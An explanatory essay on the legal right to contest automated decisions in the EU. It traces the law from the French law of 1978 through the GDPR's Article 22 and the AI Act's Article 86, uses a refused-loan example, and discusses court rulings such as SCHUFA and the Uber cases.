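# The right to challenge automated decisions under the GDPR and the EU AI Act

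## What does it mean to be able to contest an automated decision?

Banks, employers and public agencies use software to make decisions about people, or to score them before an employee decides. A right to challenge such a decision lets the person affected dispute it, have somebody reconsider it and get it corrected if it is wrong. In the European Union this right rests mainly on two laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets people contest certain automated decisions made without meaningful human involvement (Article 22). The AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations make with the help of a high-risk AI system (Article 86).

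### A refused loan

Suppose that a lender scores applicants with this formula:

score = 300 + 4 × income (in thousands of euros) − 30 × missed payments

The lender refuses anyone who scores below 400. An applicant has an income of 30, and her file shows one missed payment. Her score is 300 + 120 − 30 = 390, so the software refuses her. The missed payment is a recording error. With a correct file she would score 420 and get the loan.

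She might now want any of four things from the lender, and it is easy to run them together.

A loan applicant can ask how the score works. The lender could answer truthfully by giving her the formula, the cut-off and her own figures.

She can dispute a fact, here the missed payment. To do so, she has to know that it is in her file and have some proof that it should not be. Apart from Article 22, the GDPR gives her three rights that help, set out in the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law. Article 15 lets her access her data, Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 18 lets her demand that the lender restrict its use of the disputed data while it checks them.

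She can dispute the rule or its use in her case. Suppose the record is accurate, but she missed the payment because her bank's systems were down on the due date. She may still argue that 30 points is too heavy a penalty for one late bill, or that a rule meant to catch unreliable borrowers should not apply when a bank's technical failure caused the missed payment.

She can also demand a different decision. The lender could delete the false entry, apologise, and still leave the refusal in place, so somebody has to run the application again with the right figures and act on the result.

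### Explanation, justification and contestation

An *explanation* is an account of how a system works or why it produced a particular result. "Your income added 120 points, a missed payment took off 30, and we lend from 400" is a good explanation because it describes the computation exactly. The refusal is still wrong, because the arithmetic was correct but one of the inputs was false.

The explanation may not help the applicant notice the error, because the lender chooses what to put in it. The lender might instead tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of €32,500, which is also true (300 + 130 − 30 = 400) but doesn't mention the missed payment. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because its figure for her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. They argue that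 because such errors are more or less random, nobody can ensure that the explanation she receives will expose the error. They propose that the bank simply show her the record and ask whether it is right.

A *justification* gives the reasons why a decision is right under the rules that govern it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Henin and Le Métayer and by Tajouri and colleagues, distinguishes it from an explanation, which describes how a decision came about without giving reasons that make it acceptable. The loan refusal can be explained but not justified, because the applicant qualifies under the lender's own rule. The rule must also be justified. A lender whose formula deducted points for ethnic origin could fully explain each refusal and still break the law.

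Checking whether a decision complied with the rules is different from explaining it. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) points out that methods for explaining algorithms expose their internal logic but do not specifically reveal whether a decision complied with the relevant rules. Someone still has to compare the explanation, which may be open to more than one interpretation, with the law. On the paper's account, a procedure for contesting decisions exists to determine whether a particular decision complied, after it has been made.

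*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formally defines when a decision is wrong. In its model, a lender wants to know *y*, whether a person will repay, but cannot observe it, so it approves people whose probability of repaying exceeds some threshold. The decision that a person's true features *x* warrant at that threshold is *d(x)*. The decision the lender actually takes, using its estimated model and the features *x̃* it has on file, is *d̂(x̃)*. That decision is open to challenge on *epistemic* (evidential) grounds if *d̂(x̃)* ≠ *d(x)*, and on *normative* grounds if *d̂(x̃)* ≠ *y*, that is, if the lender has misjudged whether the person would repay.

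For the applicant, *x̃* is an income of 30 with one missed payment, and *x* is an income of 30 with none. The lender has to accept that her true features warrant a loan unless it casts doubt on its own formula, which it would hardly want to do. The normative ground covers more than errors in the file. An applicant with an accurate file might produce a signed contract for a better-paid job, which the formula doesn't take into account, as evidence that she will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out disputes about the lender's principles, such as how many good borrowers it may turn away for the sake of caution. This simplifies the theory, but a legal account has to include such disputes because the law also limits which rules a lender may adopt.

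A decision process is *contestable* if people can dispute a decision, have it reconsidered and get it corrected. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey et al., 2024) defines contestability as the ability to challenge a decision effectively, so a complaints address would not be enough if nobody read the complaints.

Huang and Grote define contestability more narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They also use "justification" only for the defence of a model as a whole, for everyone it judges, whereas the sense above covers single decisions as well. They distinguish between evidence that is enough to *trigger* a review and evidence that is enough to *overturn* the decision. A bank statement showing that the applicant paid on the date in question should surely trigger a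 review, but the lender might reasonably want confirmation from the creditor who reported the missed payment before overturning the refusal. Huang and Grote adopt the lower standard, which seems right for someone who is still outside the process and cannot see most of the evidence.

They also distinguish contestability from *recourse*, which is advice on how to get a better result next time, such as "Earn €2,500 more." This assumes the refusal was correct and leaves the applicant to improve her own position. The advice may be useful to someone whose file is accurate, but here the applicant would have to make up for a mistake in the lender's records.

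Information alone will not get her the loan, though. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, starts from a refused loan applicant much like this one and lists five ways in which a challenge can fail. Transposed to the example, they are:

- The lender gives no reason.
- It gives a reason that she has no means of checking.
- She has proof of the error and nowhere to send it.
- There is an appeals desk, but no standard for what counts as a successful appeal.
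- The lender concedes the error and changes nothing.

Stewart thinks research and regulation have concentrated on the missing reason and neglected the rest. This is a fair description of the research, but it understates what the GDPR provides, which Stewart classes among explanation requirements. The text of Article 22 lists human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view, and the right to contest the decision, and does not mention explanation.

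Explanations are still necessary, because people use them to judge whether a decision was justified and to find grounds for a review. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) makes this point and warns that the basic technical explanations now on offer will limit those grounds. Someone given a list of weights, for example, is likely to dispute the weights rather than ask whether the lender should count missed payments at all. Records matter too, because nobody can contest an input or a rule that the lender never wrote down. *Record Sufficiency* makes this point about decision records in general.

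### Who contests, and what

People other than the person refused can also contest a decision. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 14 experts in the regulation and design of AI, includes human operators and third parties alongside the people whom a decision concerns. It also distinguishes individual from collective action, and courts from other channels. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), on American public defenders who have to scrutinise AI in criminal cases, adds that people may challenge a single output, the decision that somebody based on it, or the whole system. They may do so during the system's development, while the decision is being prepared, or once it is in force.

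An operator is somebody who works with the system, such as a loan officer who sees the score of 390, finds it odd and overrides it. According to *From Stem to Stern* (2024), legal scholars have worked on a right that protects the affected individual, while design researchers have tried to build systems that developers and users can contest. The loan example suggests why neither challenger can replace the other. Unlike the applicant, the officer can stop a bad refusal before the letter goes out. But only the applicant knows that she paid, and the officer, who sees the same false entry that the software used, has no particular reason to doubt it.

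Third parties, such as unions, consumer bodies and lawyers, have the advantage of seeing many cases. If the lender has imported faulty payment data for a thousand customers, each customer sees only one odd refusal, but a consumer body that collects their complaints can see the pattern. Landau and colleagues list finding such systemic errors as one benefit of letting people challenge decisions. Third parties can also challenge a rule directly. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) notes that people can challenge a rule inside a system without referring to any particular input. For example, a union could dispute the formula a delivery platform uses to rate its riders without relying on any particular rider's rating.

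Aler Tubella and colleagues describe a challenge of this kind. After the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt, its competitor Lufthansa's automated pricing raised fares by up to 30%. Consumers complained that Lufthansa was abusing a monopoly, and Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, looked into it. Lufthansa first replied that the algorithm had acted autonomously, but the authority made clear that this was irrelevant. Evidence about the rules cleared Lufthansa: the cheaper booking classes had sold out, and prices within each class were comparable to those of earlier years. Nobody needed a full account of how the algorithm worked. Although the challenge failed, the pricing was still contestable, because being able to contest a decision means getting a proper answer, even if the answer is that the decision was right.

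### The legal cast and the legal instruments

The GDPR and the AI Act have their own names for the people in the loan example. The GDPR defines its terms in Article 4, which Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, reproduces in *CHAPTER I*. Most of the AI Act's terms appear in *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to that law.

| Name | Law | In the loan example |
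|---|---|---|
| Data subject | GDPR | The applicant, whose personal data the lender processes |
| Controller | GDPR | The lender, which decides why and how to process them |
| Supervisory authority | GDPR | The independent national data protection authority, to which she can complain |
| Affected person | AI Act | The applicant again |
| Deployer | AI Act | The lender, as the body that uses the system under its authority |
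| Provider | AI Act | The firm that develops the scoring system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name |
| Market surveillance authority | AI Act | The national authority that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems |

A lender that builds a scoring system for its own use, under its own name, is provider and deployer at once.

The two laws also apply under different conditions. The GDPR applies because the lender processes personal data by automated means, however simple the method. The AI Act applies only if the lender uses an "AI system", which by definition *infers* from its input how to generate an output. A fixed formula that the lender's staff wrote by hand probably does not do that, so the applicant might have rights under the GDPR and none under the AI Act. If a machine-learning method had derived the formula's weights from past loans, the lender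 would find it harder to deny using an AI system.

The Court of Justice of the European Union is the final authority on what EU law means, but the applicant would sue the lender in a national court. That court can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law and must then decide her case in line with the answer.

The GDPR and the AI Act are *regulations*, which are binding and apply in their entirety across the EU, according to the European Union's *Types of legislation*. The applicant can therefore rely on their text directly. A *directive* sets a goal and leaves each country to write its own law to reach it. The EU's consumer credit rules are in a directive, so her rights under them depend partly on her country's law.

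*Recitals* are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, in which the legislators give their reasons. They are not binding by themselves, but courts and scholars use them to interpret the articles. Recital 71 of the GDPR lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards for people subject to automated decisions, but Article 22 omits it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) concluded that such an explanation might help people to contest a decision but that the GDPR did not require it. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, used the recital to interpret the article and reached the opposite conclusion. Sarra argues that contesting a decision means mounting a reasoned defence, which is more than voicing an opinion or asking a human to look again, and that nobody can do this without knowing the reasons for the decision.

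## How did European law move from explaining decisions to letting people challenge them?

European law gave people ways to challenge automated decisions long before the dispute over a "right to explanation" began. France gave people a right to contest a computer's reasoning in 1978, and in 1995 the EU's first general data protection law named the chance to put one's point of view as a safeguard against automated decisions. The dispute over explanation began only in 2016, after the EU had adopted the GDPR, and grew out of a phrase that appears in the GDPR's preamble but not in its articles.

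### The French law of 1978

The French parliament settled the text of its data protection law in December 1977, and the law followed in January 1978. Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), bars courts from basing a judgment of somebody's conduct on a computer-made profile of their character. Public bodies and private firms may use a profile, but not as the only basis for such a judgment. Article 3 gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated processing when its results are used against them.

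Under Article 3 of the French law, the refused loan applicant could have disputed both the false missed payment and the 30 points that the lender deducted for it. If she disputed an entry in her file, Article 36 put the burden of proof on the lender, unless she had supplied the information herself or agreed to its disclosure. Article 3 was also broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it applied whether or not a human had taken part in the decision. However, the French law set out a procedure only for correcting data, not for contesting reasoning, and it did not require anyone to make the decision again.

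### The 1995 Data Protection Directive

The European Union (1995) took up the idea in its Data Protection Directive. In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) traces Article 15 to the French provisions and quotes the European Commission's reasons for it. In 1990 the Commission feared that people would lose their influence over important decisions if powerful institutions judged them by their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 it added that a computer's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight.

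Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision had legal effects or significantly affected them, and the processing evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness. On Bygrave's reading, a bank could still automatically refuse cash to a customer whose account was empty, but a refusal based on an automated analysis of payment history would fall under the article. The lender's score is an analysis of that kind because it includes a deduction for missed payments.

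The law made an exception for contracts. A lender could automate its decision if it granted the loan, or if it took suitable measures to protect the applicant's interests, "such as arrangements allowing him to put his point of view". The Commission had explained in 1992 how this might work for credit scoring. The lender could approve loans on the score alone, but after a negative score it might, for example, delay its final decision until somebody had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

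The directive used the words "such as" to introduce letting applicants express their point of view, so this was only an example and a lender could choose another safeguard. The directive also did not specify what a lender had to do after hearing an applicant's view. Bygrave argued from the purpose of the article that the people responsible for the decision must take the view into account before the decision is final. Even if a person successfully objected to an automated decision, the controller would have to review its criteria critically but would not have to change them. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it failed if any one of four conditions was not met.

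Article 12 added a right to "knowledge of the logic involved", at least for decisions of this kind. Bygrave concluded that a lender that has to tell people the logic must understand it and document at least the categories of data it uses and the role each one plays.

### Convention 108+

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, revised its own data protection treaty while the EU was negotiating the GDPR. Its drafters had their first proposals ready in November 2012 and tried to keep the treaty consistent with the EU reform. Ministers adopted the revised treaty, *Convention 108+* (2018), a week before the GDPR began to apply.

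Under Article 9 of the convention, nobody should be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This makes explicit a duty that Bygrave had to infer from the purpose of the 1995 directive. The convention's explanatory report treats giving one's view as a way to *challenge* the decision. People should have the chance to show that their data may be inaccurate, before it is used, or that the profile does not fit their situation. One of the report's examples is an assessment of creditworthiness by software alone.

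Article 9 also entitles people to know the reasoning behind the processing when a controller applies its results to them. A loan applicant, for example, should learn the logic that led to the decision as well as the decision itself. The explanatory report justifies this right on the ground that understanding the reasoning helps people to object or to complain to an authority. The treaty was still not in force in June 2026, with 34 ratifications, according to the Council of Europe's *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (2026).

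### How "explanation" came to stand in a recital

The GDPR's negotiators considered a binding right to explanation but did not adopt it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi describe the drafting history in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), the best-known article on the subject. The provision on automated decisions was Article 20 in the drafts and became Article 22.

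| Text | Safeguards in the binding article | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2012 | Human intervention, as an example | None |
| Parliament's report, November 2013 | Human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after it | Binding |
| Council draft, December 2014 | Human intervention, expressing one's view and contesting the decision, as examples | Recital only |
| GDPR, 2016 | At least human intervention, expressing one's view and contesting the decision | Recital 71 only |

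Parliament's amendment would have required controllers to explain decisions, but it did not include a right to contest them. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added that right and moved the explanation to a recital. In a 2015 note, the Council presidency considered that its compromise text on automated decisions reflected the views of most delegations. The final article largely follows the Council's list of safeguards but replaces "such as" with "at least", so a controller can no longer substitute a different safeguard.

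The move also left the recital's wording unclear. Parliament wanted people to receive "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", where "such assessment" meant the human one, so the explanation would have covered what the human reviewer decided. Recital 71 keeps the phrase but refers to human "intervention" where Parliament had written "assessment". Most later commentators, including Wachter and colleagues in their article, took the phrase to mean an explanation of the automated decision.

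Placing the right to an explanation in a recital mattered because recitals are not binding by themselves. Wachter and colleagues add that controllers can be fined for breaching the GDPR, and that it would be unfair to fine a lender for withholding an explanation that no article clearly required. They also infer from the drafts that legislators deliberately left the right out of the binding text. The inference is strong for Article 22, since the legislators had a binding version available, but it leaves open what other articles might require.

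### The dispute over a right to explanation

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the dispute in 2016 with a paper claiming that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues replied that people used this phrase to mean different things. An explanation of *system functionality* describes how a system works in general, which for the lender means the formula and the cut-off of 400. An explanation of a *specific decision* describes how the lender arrived at one applicant's 390. A controller can describe the system before or after a decision is made, but it can explain a specific decision only afterwards.

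They then looked in three places for a right to have specific decisions explained. Article 22(3) does not mention one. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the duty arises around the time the controller collects the data, when there is usually no decision to explain. Article 15, the right of access, was harder for them because a person can use it at any time, including after a refusal.

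Wachter and colleagues argued from the wording and history of Article 15 that it does not cover explanations of specific decisions. The article repeats the words of Articles 13 and 14 and refers to the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which makes little sense once the consequences have occurred. The German version refers to *intended* effects. If the legislators had wanted Article 15 to cover specific decisions, they argued, it would have used the language of Recital 71. National practice under the 1995 directive had also mostly limited people to general information, partly to protect trade secrets. They concluded that the GDPR grants only a limited "right to be informed", but admitted that the wording of Article 15 was not decisive and that courts might later require an explanation as one of the safeguards.

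Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), arguing that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it should at least enable that person to exercise their rights under the GDPR and human rights law. They also criticized the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a specific decision, because anyone who knows exactly how a deterministic system works and what went into it can work out the decision. In the loan example, the applicant can use the formula, the cut-off and her file to calculate her score of 390 and see which entry lowered it by 30 points. Wachter and colleagues had conceded this point for simple models that the controller fully discloses. The distinction still matters when the model is complex and the lender offers only a sentence such as "We consider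 your income and payment history."

In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé reached a similar result by reading Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22. They called the right *legibility*, meaning that people can both obtain the information and understand it. In their view, a controller must explain both how an algorithm is built and how the controller uses it in practice. A lender could describe its formula perfectly without telling an applicant whether a score of 390 means automatic refusal or review by an employee. Their strongest point is that the articles have to work together, because it would be odd to give people a right to contest a decision and then interpret the information rights too narrowly for them to use it.

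Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that either side was looking for the right thing. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they warned of a "transparency fallacy", the belief that information lets people protect themselves. Most people have too little time, money and expertise to do so. An individual explanation also reveals little about patterns across many cases, so someone treated unfairly because of their group may receive an accurate account of their own score and not notice the unfairness. Edwards and Veale put more hope in other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to erasure, impact assessments that controllers carry out beforehand, and certification. Their objection is hard to dismiss, and it also applies to a right to contest, which depends on busy people taking the trouble to use it.

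The Court of Justice eventually adopted the stronger reading of Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). Wachter and colleagues seem right that Article 22 contains no free-standing right to explanation and that the omission was deliberate. Their argument about Article 15 was weaker because it relied on the ordinary meaning of "envisaged" and on national practice that courts had hardly tested.

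### Contestation as the purpose of explanation

Scholars who began from the right to contest could avoid much of this argument. Bayamlioğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022), treats that right as the core remedy in Article 22 and works out from it what people need to know. Nobody disputes that the right to contest is binding, and it would be useless without some duty to disclose, whether or not Article 22 contains the word "explanation". Sarra's argument also starts from the right to contest.

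The list of safeguards in Article 22(3) is clear, as Wachter and colleagues found, but the GDPR does not define what it means to "contest" a decision. A court that has to interpret the word may use Recital 71 as a guide.

Starting from contestation also changes what counts as enough information. Bayamlioğlu distinguishes a first layer of transparency, information that a person can understand, from a second layer of institutional and technical measures. The first layer is limited because some systems are too complex to explain in plain terms, and controllers may have legitimate reasons to keep details from competitors or from people who would game the system. In the second layer, designers can choose models that are easier to interpret, and institutions can examine what the individual cannot. This partly addresses Edwards and Veale's concern, since the applicant no longer has to do all the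 checking herself.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban observed that recent US proposals concentrated on governing whole systems in advance, through measures such as impact assessments. They argued that individuals should also have a right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, the legal tradition that entitles people to notice and a hearing before an authority acts against them. They sorted existing procedures for contesting decisions by how precise their rules are and whether they grant substantive rights as well as procedural ones. The lender might learn from an impact assessment that its payment data are 99% accurate, but an applicant in the other 1% would still need somebody to look at her file.

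### Opaque systems and the right to a remedy

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022), the Court of Justice connected opacity with the ability to challenge a decision. A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged Belgium's law on air passenger records. Under the EU directive that this law implements, airlines send passenger data to a national unit, which checks them automatically against databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. A human must review each match individually. In 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people whom the automated checks flagged were false matches.

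The Court held that the term "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of those criteria, without human intervention or review. It added that, because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged a passenger. Using such technology could therefore deprive passengers of their right to an effective judicial remedy under Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, particularly if they wanted to show that the result was discriminatory.

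The judgment also requires different amounts of information at different stages of the challenge. Before going to court, a person must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue, but the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves. Once the case is in court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs apply them. The person concerned must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at stake.

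Not all of this ruling applies directly to a private lender's decisions. The Court was interpreting a directive on surveillance by public authorities, and its ban concerned systems that revise their own criteria. A model that stops learning before it is used might count as pre-determined and still be just as hard to understand. The Court's reasoning about remedies would also apply to that model, because a court cannot properly review a decision if nobody can explain what produced it.

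### How individual remedies entered the AI Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave people affected by AI systems no right to complain, receive an explanation or contest a decision. The Commission had modelled the proposal on product safety law, which imposes duties on those who make and use a product and leaves enforcement to the authorities. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission said it expected better documentation and strong checks by authorities to make redress possible under other laws. The EU's data protection authorities, in a joint opinion of June 2021, called the absence of affected individuals from the proposal a blind spot.

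The two remedies were introduced at different times. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 would have let any person complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. Parliament's position of June 2023 also included a right to complain, and added a right to take the authority to court and a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affected someone. Negotiators kept the rights to complain (now Article 85) and to an explanation (now Article 86), but dropped the separate right to go to court.

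In *The Right to Explanation*, Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) contrast this explicit right with the GDPR's "meaningful information", which they regard as primarily a right to information about the decision-making process. The Act's legislators put the word "explanation", which the GDPR's legislators had left in a recital, into a binding article, but they did not add the GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

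The final AI Act also narrowed the explanation. Parliament's version covered the main parameters of the decision "and the related input data". Article 86 covers the role of the AI system and the "main elements of the decision". The reference to input data would have been useful to the loan applicant, since her problem was a false input. To be sure of seeing the missed payment, she would still have to request her file under Article 15 of the GDPR.

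## When does the GDPR let a person contest an automated decision?

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to contest some automated decisions. The decision must meet the conditions in Article 22(1), which exclude any decision in which a human plays a real part, and the controller must rely on a contract or the affected person's explicit consent. If the controller relies on a statute instead, the right to contest has to come from that statute. If the controller can rely on none of these, the automated decision is unlawful.

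### The conditions in Article 22(1)

Article 22(1) protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling means using software to evaluate a person from their data, such as how reliable they are or how well they work. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the company involved, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22(1) applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant.

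The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly, so even a calculated number can count as a decision. Recital 71 gives two examples of decisions that Article 22 covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

The usual guide to what counts as a serious effect is WP251, a set of guidelines that the national data protection authorities revised in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the authorities' joint body under the GDPR, later endorsed them. The guidelines are not binding, but the same authorities handle complaints. Under them, the loss of a statutory benefit or the cancellation of a contract is a legal effect. An effect is similarly significant if it can considerably change somebody's circumstances, behaviour or choices, last a long time, or exclude the person from something.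 Typical areas are credit, jobs, health care and education. Targeted advertising usually doesn't qualify, but it might if a firm keeps showing adverts for high-interest loans to people it knows are in financial trouble.

The loan applicant's case is easy if the lender's software refuses everybody who scores below 400 and nobody looks at the result.

### Contract, statute or consent

Article 22(2) lets a controller automate such a decision in three situations, and the source of the right to contest depends on which one applies.

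| Basis for automating | Condition | Source of the right to contest |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person | Article 22(3) |
| Statute | EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards | The authorising law |
| Consent | The person has explicitly agreed | Article 22(3) |

Most of the argument about the contract exception concerns the word "necessary". WP251 reads it narrowly, so automation is not necessary if the controller could achieve the same goal in another effective but less intrusive way. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist. On this reading, an online lender with thousands of applications a day would have a better case for automation than a lender with a dozen, which would struggle to show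 that its staff could not read them.

The GDPR requires people to give consent freely. A lender that refuses to consider anyone who withholds consent would have difficulty showing that it was freely given, because an applicant who needs the money has little choice.

Public agencies will often rely on a statute to authorise automated decisions, and Recital 71 gives monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example. Article 22(3) does not apply to these decisions, so a taxpayer who wants to contest one has to find the procedure in the authorising law. Article 22(2)(b) requires only that this law lay down "suitable measures" and does not list any.

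In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice narrowed this difference. It used Recital 71 to interpret "suitable measures" and concluded that an authorising law must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision. The law must also require the controller to use appropriate statistical methods, keep the risk of errors low, correct inaccuracies and prevent discriminatory effects. National legislators also cannot use the exception to authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles.

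A statute without these safeguards therefore does not authorise the automated decision, and the rule in Article 22(1) applies to the agency. This helps the taxpayer in principle, but she would have to argue that the statute itself falls short of EU law, which is much harder than asking an official to look at her file again.

### Sensitive data

Article 22(4) restricts automated decisions based on data that the GDPR specially protects. These are data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify somebody, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A controller may base an automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases.

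If the lender wanted its software to take an applicant's illness into account, it would need her explicit consent, even if it could show that automating the decision was necessary for the loan contract.

The restriction also covers data from which somebody can deduce a sensitive fact, as the Court of Justice held in *OT* (C-184/20, August 2022). The case concerned declarations of interests that named an official's spouse or partner and so indirectly revealed sexual orientation. A credit model that uses card payments to a clinic or a church could likewise be using sensitive data, even if it has no field called "health" or "religion".

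### When a credit score is itself the decision

Lenders often buy credit scores from an agency, and until December 2023 it was unclear whether Article 22 applied to the agency. The SCHUFA case was the Court of Justice's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes.

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts whether consumers will pay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that they will behave as the group has behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not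 SCHUFA, made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Wiesbaden court had noticed a gap in the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. If the lender alone made the decision, those rules would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring. They might require the lender to explain it, but the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. This could have left OQ without an explanation.

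The Court of Justice closed this gap. It held that an agency takes an automated decision when it automatically produces a score of a person's ability to pay and a third party "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The score therefore played a determining role, and treating it as only preparation for the bank's decision would have made Article 22 easy to circumvent.

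The judgment does not define "strongly". It is enough that a low score leads the bank to refuse in almost all cases, but the Court gave no percentage and did not discuss a bank that follows the score seven times out of ten. The Court also said little about whether the processing was *solely* automated, because the German court's question had described the scoring as automated.

The Court left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. The only statute that might authorise it was section 31 of Germany's data protection act. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that section, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. If section 31 was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of Article 22(1).

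Section 31 also limits which unpaid debts may count towards an agency's score. A debt can count if the creditor has sent two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and has warned the debtor that an agency might take the debt into account, provided the debtor has not contested it. A debt can also count on other grounds, such as a final court judgment. Still, a debtor who objects in time can sometimes keep a disputed debt out of the score, which is better than having to correct the score after a refusal.

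If an agency, instead of the lender, applies the formula in the loan example and sends the lender the number 390, what the applicant can do under Article 22 depends on how the lender uses that number.

- If the lender's software refuses everyone below 400, the agency's score and the lender's refusal are both automated decisions.
- If a loan officer genuinely considers each file but ends up refusing almost everyone below 400, the score is still an automated decision. The refusal itself may not be one.
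- If the officer treats the score as one factor among several and often approves people with 390, Article 22 probably covers neither.

In the middle case, she might get the agency to delete the false record of a missed payment and raise her score to 420, but the agency cannot grant the loan, and Article 22 might not require the lender to decide again.

The agency also needs a basis for producing the score, and it has no contract with her. Article 22(2)(a) refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", so the agency might argue that her loan contract with the lender qualifies. It would then have to show that the score was necessary for that contract. Otherwise it needs her explicit consent or a statute with the required safeguards.

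### Meaningful human involvement

A controller can stay outside Article 22 by having a person take part in the decision, but under WP251 a token gesture does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies a computer's result without any real influence on it, but not if the software only makes a recommendation and the employee weighs other factors before deciding.

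In the loan example, an officer who sees "390, refuse" and can only click "confirm" is not meaningfully involved under these guidelines. The same is true of an officer who could approve the loan in theory but has forty seconds for each file and no access to the payment records. An officer who opens the file, can telephone the applicant and may approve a loan despite a score below 400 is meaningfully involved, even if they also refuse the loan.

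The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to ride-hailing platforms on 4 April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud, which its software had helped to detect. The company argued that a specialised team of employees had made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found on the evidence that the human contribution was little more than symbolic, because Uber had not made clear how much influence its employees had on the outcome and the drivers had not had a chance to give their side before losing their accounts.

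The court also dealt with drivers' requests for information from Uber and its competitor Ola. It treated Uber's automated matching and pricing of rides as decisions that significantly affected drivers, and did the same for Ola's use of fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. The same system allocates every ride, so it affects a driver's total income even though losing any one ride hardly matters.

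Uber lost on the deactivations largely because it could not show what its employees had done. This is probably the most useful part of the ruling for other cases, because an outsider can almost never prove that a reviewer approved a decision without examining it. The GDPR makes controllers responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its principles, so it is reasonable to expect a company that relies on human review to have records of it.

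In December 2023, within weeks of the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a program that the public employment service, AMS, had developed to estimate jobseekers' chances on the labour market. AMS advisers were supposed to make the final decision on what support each person received. The court held that the case depended on whether the advisers' decisions relied heavily on the program's estimate, not on their formal role, and sent it back for a lower court to find out.

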